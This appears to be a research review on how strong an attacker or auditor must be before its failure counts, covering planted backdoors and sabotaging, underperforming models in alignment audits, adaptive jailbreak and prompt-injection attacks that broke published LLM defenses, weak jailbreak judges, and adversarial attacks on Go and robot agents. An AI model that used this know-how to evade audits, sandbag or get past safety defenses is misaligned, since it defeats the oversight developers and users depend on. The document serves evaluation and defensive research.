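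A planted behavior can also reveal which stage of an audit failed. Treutlein and colleagues ran Anthropic's usual automated audit, which produced about 2,100 conversations. The notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage, but the agent left this evidence out of its overall summary for two of the three saboteurs, so the fault was in the summary rather than the search. The human researcher found the sabotage within two hours by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

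### False alarms

A model's output shows whether a perturbed image fooled it, but an auditor who suspects a language model of having a planted behavior can be wrong. An auditor who accuses every model will catch every planted behavior, so tests on language models also need models without one, to count false accusations.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a model to write insecure code when its instructions suggested that it was working with other AI agents. An automated auditor that looked at 36 of the model's outputs reported a hidden rule in all 10 runs, but it also reported one in 9 of 10 runs on the unmodified model. Whether the auditor named the right trigger was much more informative, since it did so in 9 of 10 runs on the trained model and in none on the unmodified one. The experiment used only one model of each kind, and naming the trigger in none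 of the ten unmodified-model runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about a quarter.

Taylor and colleagues made false alarms more likely by giving models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the human team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and accused all three harmless ones, so accusing all five would have been more accurate. When Taylor and colleagues let the team train the models, one correct example of a test answer restored both underperforming models to full ability. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

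### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these tests is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or different in kind. The AuditBench results show how much the method of planting matters. Some models learned a behavior from documents describing it and others from example conversations, and some were also trained more strictly against confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. The best tool overall makes the model continue raw text instead of answering in a chat. With it, the agent found 86.6 percent of behaviors in the easiest group, but in the hardest group no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

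Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that even their hardest models may be too easy to audit. Training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small, recognizable part of its internal workings, whereas a natural problem might be spread more widely. Treutlein and colleagues have a similar concern about one of their techniques, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer. The technique drew out admissions of sabotage, but it may work only on models trained the way theirs were, and those models made no effort to hide the sabotage.

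Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Natural flaws arise by accident in training, but in Taylor and colleagues' experiment a team of people designed the models to defeat the auditors. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the auditors' basic methods had mostly worked.

An attacker that finds one kind of planted flaw may miss another. One published scanner for backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a trigger) samples text from a model without a prompt, on the assumption that the memorized trigger will appear. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this sampling on a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it.

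The agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviors also found unexpected, unplanted behavior in Claude 4 models, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. This is good evidence that the agent can find more than planted flaws, but its detection rate for natural problems is unknown because nobody knows how many it missed.

The best available answer to the objection is to plant several kinds of flaw, by different methods and at different levels of difficulty, and to report each result separately. The researcher should also confirm that each flaw is present. Taylor and colleagues gave each underperforming model a password that restored its abilities, and required its score on at least one test to rise by at least 10 percentage points with the password. The flaws should also be new to the attacker. The hidden goal in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing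 agents* had already been used to develop the agents, which may have inflated their results on it.

### What a pass or a fail allows

If an attacker misses a planted flaw of reasonable difficulty, its failure against the original target is not good evidence that the target is robust, though the target may still be. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding an error in a proof, which leaves the theorem unsupported but does not make it false. An attack's successes still count if it fails the test. Four of the stronger attacks that broke the 13 defenses failed the binarization test, probably because even better attacks exist.

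A pass rules out some explanations for the attacker's failure, and how much it adds depends on the detection rate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a certain kind of flaw. An auditor who finds such flaws with probability $d$, and never raises a false alarm, reports nothing. The chance that the flaw is there is now

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-d)}{0.5\,(1-d)+0.5}=\frac{1-d}{2-d}.$$

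Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of having a flaw, and an auditor finds none. If the auditor's success rate is 51.3 percent, the average for the easiest AuditBench models, the chance falls to 33 percent. If it is 22.2 percent, the average for the hardest, the chance falls only to 44 percent. An auditor who finds 95 percent of such flaws would bring it down to about 5 percent. These figures apply only to natural flaws that are as easy to find as the planted ones.

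## How hard an attacker must search before its failure counts

An attacker that finds most planted flaws can still fail against a real target because it stopped searching too soon. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a failure shows only that this particular search didn't find one. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that searches for prompt injections against AI agents, reports results without confidence intervals on the grounds that a single success is enough to show what an attacker can do. That argument doesn't apply to a failed run, because a second run might have succeeded.

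### Exploitability

Game theorists measure a player's worst case by its *exploitability*, which is how much the player loses to the best possible response when its policy is frozen:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-v(\pi,b(\pi))$$

Here $\pi$ is the target's policy, $b(\pi)$ is the opponent that does the most damage to it, and $v(\pi,b(\pi))$ is the target's expected score against that opponent. The value $v^*$ is the target's expected score if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, $v^*$ is zero. If a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the most damaging opponent always picks paper. The player then loses 0.25 points per round on average, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

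A skilled player can be a poor attacker. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who picks all three options equally often plays perfectly in the game-theoretic sense but only breaks even against a player who favors rock. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result in Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker. Against a poorly trained agent, a nearly perfect player won only 30 percent of what the best response could have won.

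Calculating the best response exactly means going through the whole game, which is impossible for no-limit poker, with about $10^{160}$ decision points. Timbers and colleagues instead freeze the target, as in the single-agent baselines, and train a new attacker against it. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on what the best response would win. In two small games where the best response could be calculated exactly, the attackers won 86 to 99.6 percent as much as it would.

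They also tested the learned attacker against three very simple players in Texas Hold'em with restricted bet sizes, and compared it with an older method that looks only a short way ahead and assumes the target will always call. The table shows the share of the exact exploitability that each method found.

| Target | Learned attacker | Older poker method |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
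| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of the damage against a different target, but against every target at least one of the two found 98.9 percent or more. If nobody can calculate a target's exploitability, a researcher with only one method would not know whether that method handles the target badly.

In chess, the same training failed completely against all but an early version of the target program. Timbers and colleagues attribute this to the attacker starting from random play, never winning a game and so never receiving a reward to learn from, rather than to the program's strength. They suggest starting from an attacker that already plays reasonably well. *VGC-Bench* (2025), which trains agents for competitive Pokémon battles, did this by starting its attacker as a copy of an agent trained by imitation. After 3 million training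 steps, the attacker won about 100 percent of its games against each of four leading agents. One of the benchmark's agents had won games against a human player who had qualified for the world championships.

### Attackers tuned to each target

Poorly chosen settings for a fresh attacker, such as its learning rate, can make a fragile target look robust. In a 2026 study of simulated robots, Andam and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They trained targets with six defenses and attacked each with 432 configurations of one learned attacker, PA-AD. PA-AD learns which action would most harm the target's performance, then calculates a change to the target's observations that pushes it toward that action.

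For each defense, they listed the strongest 5 percent of configurations, about 22 of them. They measured the overlap between lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 that share four configurations have a similarity of $4/40=0.1$. The similarities were low, so settings that worked well against one defense were usually not among the best against another. A developer who takes an attacker's settings from an earlier paper is therefore likely to get a weak attacker.

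The main results come from 2,328 attackers trained against each target agent, compared with 30 to about 200 in earlier work. Of these, 1,296 were PA-AD attackers, 600 were SA-RL attackers, a type that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, and 432 were Robust SARSA attackers. Robust SARSA estimates how valuable each action is to the target and steers the target toward bad ones. The table shows the lowest return that any attacker of each type produced against each of four targets.

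| Robot and defense | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Walker2d, Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

Of the six defenses tested on HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL had the highest return without an attack and the lowest under attack. Andam and colleagues reimplemented the earlier methods and left out a robustness term that previous work had often added, so the original WocaR-RL may do better under attack.

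The two Walker2d rows show why testing with one type of attacker is not enough. Of the three types, SA-RL was the weakest against PA-ATLA and the strongest against Advis, Andam and colleagues' defense. A test with SA-RL alone would have put PA-ATLA far ahead, at 4,701 to 2,155. When all three types are used and each defense is judged against its strongest attacker, Advis is ahead, at 2,155 to 1,624.

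Choosing the lowest of 2,328 measured returns exaggerates the damage, but only slightly, because each measurement covers 1,000 episodes.

### Why averages over attackers mislead

A researcher with thousands of attackers has to decide how to combine their results. Suppose 100 attackers face two agents. Agent A scores 5,000 against 95 of them and nothing against the other five. Agent B scores 4,000 against each of the 100. Agent A has the higher mean, 4,750, and the higher median, 5,000, but anyone who finds one of the five strong attackers can keep it from scoring at all. Andam and colleagues found a real case when they compared five agents. The agent with the highest mean and median scored almost nothing against some attackers.

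They recommend the minimum return and the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst attackers only. If $R_{(1)}\le R_{(2)}\le\dots\le R_{(n)}$ are the returns against $n$ attackers in ascending order, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_{(i)},\qquad k=\alpha n.$$

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 4,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0 | 4,000 |
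| CVaR, worst 10% | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 4,500 | 4,000 |
| Mean | 4,750 | 4,000 |

The ranking changes when $\alpha$ passes 25 percent. In the actual experiments on Walker2d, Advis beat SA-Reg for $\alpha$ up to about 2 percent, and SA-Reg did better above that. Andam and colleagues recommend a small $\alpha$ when even rare failures are unacceptable.

One weakness of CVaR is that it depends on which attackers the researcher includes. If the researcher adds 100 useless attackers to the example, the worst 5 percent becomes ten attackers instead of five, and agent A's CVaR rises from 0 to 2,500 although the agent hasn't changed. Extra attackers can never raise the minimum score, so researchers should always report it alongside the CVaR.

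### Adaptive attacks on published defenses

An *adaptive attack* is designed for a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. Almost no evaluations of image-classifier defenses used one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all 13 of the defenses they examined, which came from leading conferences. Most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but often they had reused one that broke an earlier defense without adjusting it for the new defense. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones they replaced. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on every defense.

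Five years later, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that included two of the same researchers, found that evaluations of language-model defenses had become even worse. They tested 12 defenses against prompt injections and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested only with fixed lists of known attacks or with general-purpose attacks given little computation.

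The 12 defenses were of four kinds. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate model to filter out attacks, and two hide a secret check from the attacker. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work:

- A gradient-based search over the words of the prompt.
- A language model trained by reinforcement learning, which received the methods section of the paper describing the defense.
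- An evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts.
- A competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Attackers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent, and the rate against Circuit Breakers, which trains models against jailbreaks, reached 100 percent. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to make sure the attackers had not just exploited flaws in the scoring program.

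The next table compares a fixed attack with the evolutionary search for six of the conditions, on two models from 2025.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
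| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A developer who used it to test a new defense on this model would have measured a perfect result even if the defense did nothing.

The search results varied more by model and defense than the headline figure shows. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a prompt, made almost no difference on Gemini but lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent. PIGuard, a filter, resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 percent.

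The search also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defense worked. The defense MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and compares what the model does in the two runs. On a Llama model, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run and 95 percent when the attacker had a full description of the defense.

The reinforcement-learning attacker could read about each defense, so it automated part of the adaptation that Tramèr and colleagues had considered impossible to automate. This automation was still incomplete. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the competition and the evolutionary search covered, while the search succeeded in 69 percent with up to 800 queries per scenario. The search therefore failed in about nine scenarios where a weakness existed. Three participants tried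 all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the search did better than the other two.

### Fresh attackers against retrained targets

A developer can respond to a successful attack by training the target on it, and the old attack then usually fails. *AutoDojo* reruns its search against the retrained defense. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (Ikeda, 2025), a small study of quantum computing, attacked a neural network that reads eight bits of measurements and predicts whether a quantum computation contains an error. The attacker flipped bits to cause false alarms and succeeded 91.2 percent of the time, usually with one flip. After adversarial training, the same attacker succeeded 16.2 percent of the time. A new attacker, trained from scratch, targeted a bit that the first had not exploited.

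Ikeda does not give the new attacker's overall success rate, so the true improvement is unknown. Eight bits have only 256 possible patterns, so Ikeda could have found the exact worst case by trying every change to each one.

No such shortcut exists for Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, lost to the group-capturing attack of 2022, and its developer then added positions from that attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original attacker's win rate fell to zero. After further training against the defended program, the attacker won 92 percent of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. This training took 8 percent as much computation as the defense.

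A second, stronger defense used nine rounds of training. In each round, the program trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved program. The third defense was a Go program with a different kind of neural network.

How often an attacker wins depends on how many positions, or visits, the program examines before each move. KataGo plays better than any human with about 64 visits. The table includes one result from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organization FAR.AI.

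| Target | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without captured groups | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained group-capturing attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another retrained attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Last attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
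| Program after nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different kind of network | Retrained group-capturing attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The new attacker in the sixth row was trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the target. It started from an early version of the 2022 attacker, saved before that attacker had learned to capture large groups. It had no access to the intermediate versions of the program but still learned a group-capturing attack.

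The program still had a serious weakness that two new attackers failed to find. When the program used 4,096 visits, the first attacker's win rate stopped rising at 4 percent, and the second attacker also stopped improving. Yet the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42 percent of games when the program used 16 times as many visits. The same thing happened during the nine rounds. Three intermediate versions of the program resisted their own attackers fairly well, but the last attacker beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had become stuck.

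The defenses did help. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games against attackers it had trained on, and new attacks took more computation at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as the defense.

### Certificates as a limit from the other side

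An attack shows that the worst case is at least this bad. A *certificate* is a proof that it is no worse than some limit. For an image classifier, the two enclose the true figure:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses two common kinds of certificate. The first calculates a range for each number inside the network as the input varies within the budget. It certifies an image if these ranges guarantee that the correct class scores higher than every other class.

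These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose a network calculates $h_1=x+1$ and $h_2=x$, and the correct class leads by $h_1-h_2$, which is always 1. If $x$ can be anywhere from 0 to 2, then $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $h_2$ between 0 and 2. A method that treats the two ranges separately can only guarantee a lead of at least $1-2=-1$, so it cannot certify the image even though no attack can succeed. Better methods track how the two values are related, which takes more computation.

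The second kind, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If $p$ is a lower estimate of the share of noisy copies that get this answer, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the answer cannot change for any perturbation whose overall length is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, $R$ is 0.32. The number of copies also limits the certificate. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, $p$ is only about 0.9993 at the 99.9 percent confidence level the paper uses, so $R$ cannot exceed about 0.80. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, and says nothing about the network's answer to a single image.

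Suppose a classifier has 60 percent accuracy under attack and 35 percent certified accuracy. The attack has broken 40 percent of the images, and the certificate covers 35 percent. Each image in the remaining 25 percent is one that either a better attack would break or a better proof would cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates as "rigorous but often conservative," which would suggest that the gap comes from the proof, but a wide gap can also come from a weak attack.

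Andam and colleagues measured how far a perturbation could shift a robot's choice of action. A ten-step search found far smaller shifts than the calculated limit allowed. Another method found larger shifts in a single step, so at least part of the gap came from the weakness of the ten-step search. They also found that the original code for the ten-step search added far too little noise early in training, so the search barely left its starting point, where the gradient is zero. This error had been copied into most later programs.

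Some published gaps between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are hard to interpret because the attack and the certificate limit the perturbation in different ways. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), accuracy under attack is well above certified accuracy for small perturbations. But the attack limits the change to each pixel, while the certificate limits the perturbation's overall length, so the gap does not measure how loose the certificate is.

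Exact methods can close the gap on small networks, such as the digit classifiers that Wong and colleagues checked. Progress on harder images is slow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.37 percentage points on two standard image sets over the best earlier networks of the same general type.

For many targets, no useful certificate exists. A proof about one of a robot's actions does not give a tight limit on its return over hundreds of steps, and a game of Go is far too large for an exact calculation. A chatbot's users can type anything, so no small region around a prompt contains the attacks developers worry about.

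Some AI agents can have a different kind of guarantee. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. The two most robust defenses in *AutoDojo*, CaMeL and ROPE, similarly restrict where an agent's tool inputs may come from rather than trying to recognize malicious text. Planning ahead suits only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

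### When to stop searching

Without a certificate, the researcher has to stop searching at some point without knowing whether a stronger attack exists. A common rule is to train the attacker until its success rate levels off, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does to estimate exploitability. This rule would have given the wrong answer in several of the cases above. The chess attacker never began to improve, and the new Go attackers leveled off while a stronger attack existed. The search by Nasr and colleagues mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but its results varied widely between runs, and they suspect that several independent runs would have found more.

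An evaluation is more informative when it plots the best attack found so far against total effort and increases that effort in more than one way. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) plots the accuracy of image classifiers as the number of attack steps rises from 10 to 500. Two earlier defenses lose accuracy sharply as the steps increase, which a ten-step test would have missed. Weak attackers can also hide differences between defenses. On three of the four tasks in *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), the training methods were almost indistinguishable under weak adversaries, but one was clearly more robust under strong ones.

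A researcher can also search harder by trying more configurations. Picking 30 of 432 at random gives about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of the best 22, but only a 7 percent chance of including the very best. That may be enough if the best 22 do similar damage, but not if only one configuration finds the flaw. Andam and colleagues compared random selections of 7, 14, 28 and 56 configurations with their full grid for one type of attacker. The larger selections came close to the strongest attack in the grid, but none beat it.

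A reasonable rule is to stop searching when doubling the effort has produced no stronger attack, provided that the extra effort included new starting points, new settings and at least one different method. Researchers should report the total effort, because the failure is evidence only about attackers with similar resources.

The main objection to requiring such a thorough search is the amount of computation it takes. Andam and colleagues needed about 8,300 processor-hours per robot to test six defenses, or about 14 hours per defense on a machine with 100 processor cores. The Go experiments needed far more, with 1,401 GPU-days for one attacker. A small laboratory could not repeat the Go experiments for every new version of a program.

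Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. Cryptography can rely on the difficulty of an attack because breaking a good code would take more computation than anyone has. They argue that a defense offers no comparable security if a cluster of GPUs can break it within 24 hours.

A developer might still value a defense that forces attackers to use more computation or more queries, and some defenses do. Against the Go program with nine rounds of training, an attacker needed slightly more than four times as much computation when the program quadrupled its visits to 1,024. Other defenses add almost no effort for the attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defense and 14 with Spotlighting. Measuring these differences required an attacker strong enough to succeed, so a developer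 who promises only to make attacks harder also needs to run an extensive search.

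## Whether a successful attack shows a real weakness

A long search will usually produce some successes, but not all of them show a weakness in the target. The task may have been impossible for any agent, for example, or the program that scored the answer may have made a mistake. False successes make an attacker look better than it is. They can also harm the target, because in adversarial training the developer then trains the target on them.

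### Tasks that no agent could complete

In a simulator, an attacker can cause a failure by creating a situation in which no action could prevent it. Each driving test in the fuzzing study by Kang and colleagues is a list of 66 numbers that set the route, the weather, the positions of other vehicles and so on. Nobody can tell from the numbers whether the car has a safe path.

This is why Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent completed the same case. For each task, they used the agent with the lowest failure rate on random cases as the second agent.

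| Task | Target's failure rate on random cases | Second agent's failure rate on random cases |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.1% | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | 1.6% | 0% |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 2.5% |

If the second agent succeeds, the case can be solved, at least by an agent with the same sensors and controls. The difference between the two agents' returns is also a rough estimate of regret, with the second agent used in place of the best possible policy.

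If the second agent fails, the case may be impossible, or it may be hard for both agents. The check discards the case either way, so it also discards real failures that the two agents share. In CARLA, the second agent failed on 25 of every 1,000 random cases and the target on 72. If the target failed on all 25 cases that the second agent failed, the check would discard about 35 percent of the target's failures. The loss could be larger in an attack, because attackers look for hard cases.

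Shared failures may also be the ones a developer most needs to know about, since two agents trained in the same simulator can have the same weakness. A developer can list the discarded cases separately and test them on a third agent, or have a person review them.

### Judges that count useless answers

Scoring is a common source of false successes in attacks on language models. Many early studies counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase, such as "I cannot help with that." Nguyen and colleagues show that this can greatly overstate success. One of their attacks translates a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. Its success rate was 96.0 percent when scored by a search for refusal phrases, the highest of eight attacks, but 2.7 percent, the lowest, when scored by a language model that rated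 how specific and convincing each answer was.

They then read 50 of the answers from one model. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had already found this problem with the same kind of attack. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43 percent of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent. They then compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

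| Judge | Average score minus average human score |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the answer is | +0.21 |
| Judge from the PAIR attack | +0.15 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 |

StrongREJECT, their own judge, asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is:

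$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 0 or 1. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5 and rescales both ratings to a range of 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse and is rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores $(0.25+0.5)/2\approx0.38$.

Souly and colleagues also found a reason why the other judges usually scored attacks too highly. They tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers forbidden requests even without an attack, so an attack can change only the quality of its answers. The attacks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. A judge that checks only for refusals will therefore tend to overrate these attacks.

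### Error rates of newer judges

Judges have improved since then. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of answers that people had labeled. The most accurate, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly counted 5.8 percent of the failed attacks in one set as successes, and 3.9 percent in the other. Its developers also built the first set, which may have helped it there, but it was the most accurate on the second set too.

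A judge can get the overall success rate nearly right and still be wrong about many individual answers. Mu's second set has 330 answers, none of them refusals, and people labeled 73 as successful attacks. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5 percent accurate on this set. The published figures imply that it labeled 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its total was only 16 percent too high, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

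The formula for success over repeated tries applies to a judge's mistakes too. If a judge wrongly accepts 3.9 percent of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 is

$$1-(1-0.039)^{100}\approx 98\%.$$

So even the best judge in Mu's comparison could mark almost every request as broken if the attacker draws 100 harmless answers to each. Plain refusals are easier to recognize, so the problem is worst when an attack produces many answers that are neither refusals nor useful.

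*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers ran five common attacks on four models and kept only the answers that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. People rated 6,642 of these answers and found 1,437, or 22 percent, harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The raters counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its information was wrong, so their standard was not especially strict.

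The study then gave four other judges an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers from this collection. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. This result does not apply to all answers, because the collection left out everything that StrongREJECT had scored as safe, including most of the plain refusals. On Mu's first set, which includes refusals, the HarmBench classifier was 88.3 percent accurate. But the lower figure is still a serious concern, because the successes that researchers report are the answers that a judge has flagged.

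Some attacks benefit from these errors more than others. Best-of-N resamples with small random changes to the text and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's *precision* (the share of flagged answers that are really harmful). Another attack, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's score to improve its prompts, so it can learn to fool the judge instead of the target. Human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed.

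Multiplying by precision is a rough correction, because it treats each request as if it had only one flagged answer. If precision is 22 percent and a request has ten flagged answers, the chance that at least one is real is $1-0.78^{10}\approx92\%$, assuming independent errors. Errors on the same request are probably related, so the true chance is lower. The study recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

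Adding more judges is a less reliable solution. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. They may share a sensitivity to style, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes in its review of earlier work. In a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, starting an answer with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 percent.

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the answers the judge flagged for that attack. A sample of 100 gives the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real failures, to within about 10 percentage points. Precision measured on another attack or target may not apply, since judges' accuracy varied considerably between combinations of attack and target.

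### Altered text with a different correct answer

An attacker that rewrites text can also change the right answer, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The image classifiers described earlier rarely have this problem, because a picture of a dog still looks like a dog after a small enough change to its pixels.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One film review praised the makers for a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride." The attack TextFooler changed this to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike," and the classifier switched from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, but most readers would also call the altered review negative.

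Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed an average of at least 4 as the standard. Both attacks fell short, with TextFooler averaging 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Earlier studies had instead asked how similar the two texts were, but people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

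They then tightened TextFooler's rules on substitutions until the results met the human standard, and added a grammar checker. The search method stayed the same, but the success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent. Some of the lost successes may have been real, since a strict automatic rule also blocks some harmless substitutions. The attacks that still succeeded are much better evidence of a weakness.

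Loose rules also distorted a comparison between the two attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler accepted replacement words with similarity scores as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. Under the same rules, GeneticAttack's search was more successful.

These false successes also affected training. A classifier became less accurate when trained on TextFooler's original output, but not when trained on the stricter version's output.

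Preserving the meaning of a text usually preserves the correct answer, but not always. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. The safest test is to have people do the target model's task on the altered text without seeing the original.

### The passing attack on KataGo

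An attack can also succeed because of the game's rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes two attacks on KataGo. The first won in a way that many Go players would not accept as a win, and the second is the group-capturing attack from earlier sections.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The first attacker took one corner of the board and scattered a few weak stones across the rest, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, apparently because it was so far ahead. The attacker passed too, and won on points. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting, and KataGo would have won easily. Under the computer rules in the experiment, the stones stayed on the board, so KataGo got no points for the areas around them.

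This attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo's strongest network at the time, which was playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

Some people objected that KataGo was only playing the way humans do, and that the attack exploited the scoring. The researchers replied that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. KataGo also lost under rules it had trained on at least as often as any other set, and the network was given those rules as an input.

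KataGo's predictions support this reply. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its predicted chance of winning was always above 99.5 percent, and its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The attacker's network evaluated the same games almost perfectly, so the outcome was not too hard for a neural network to predict.

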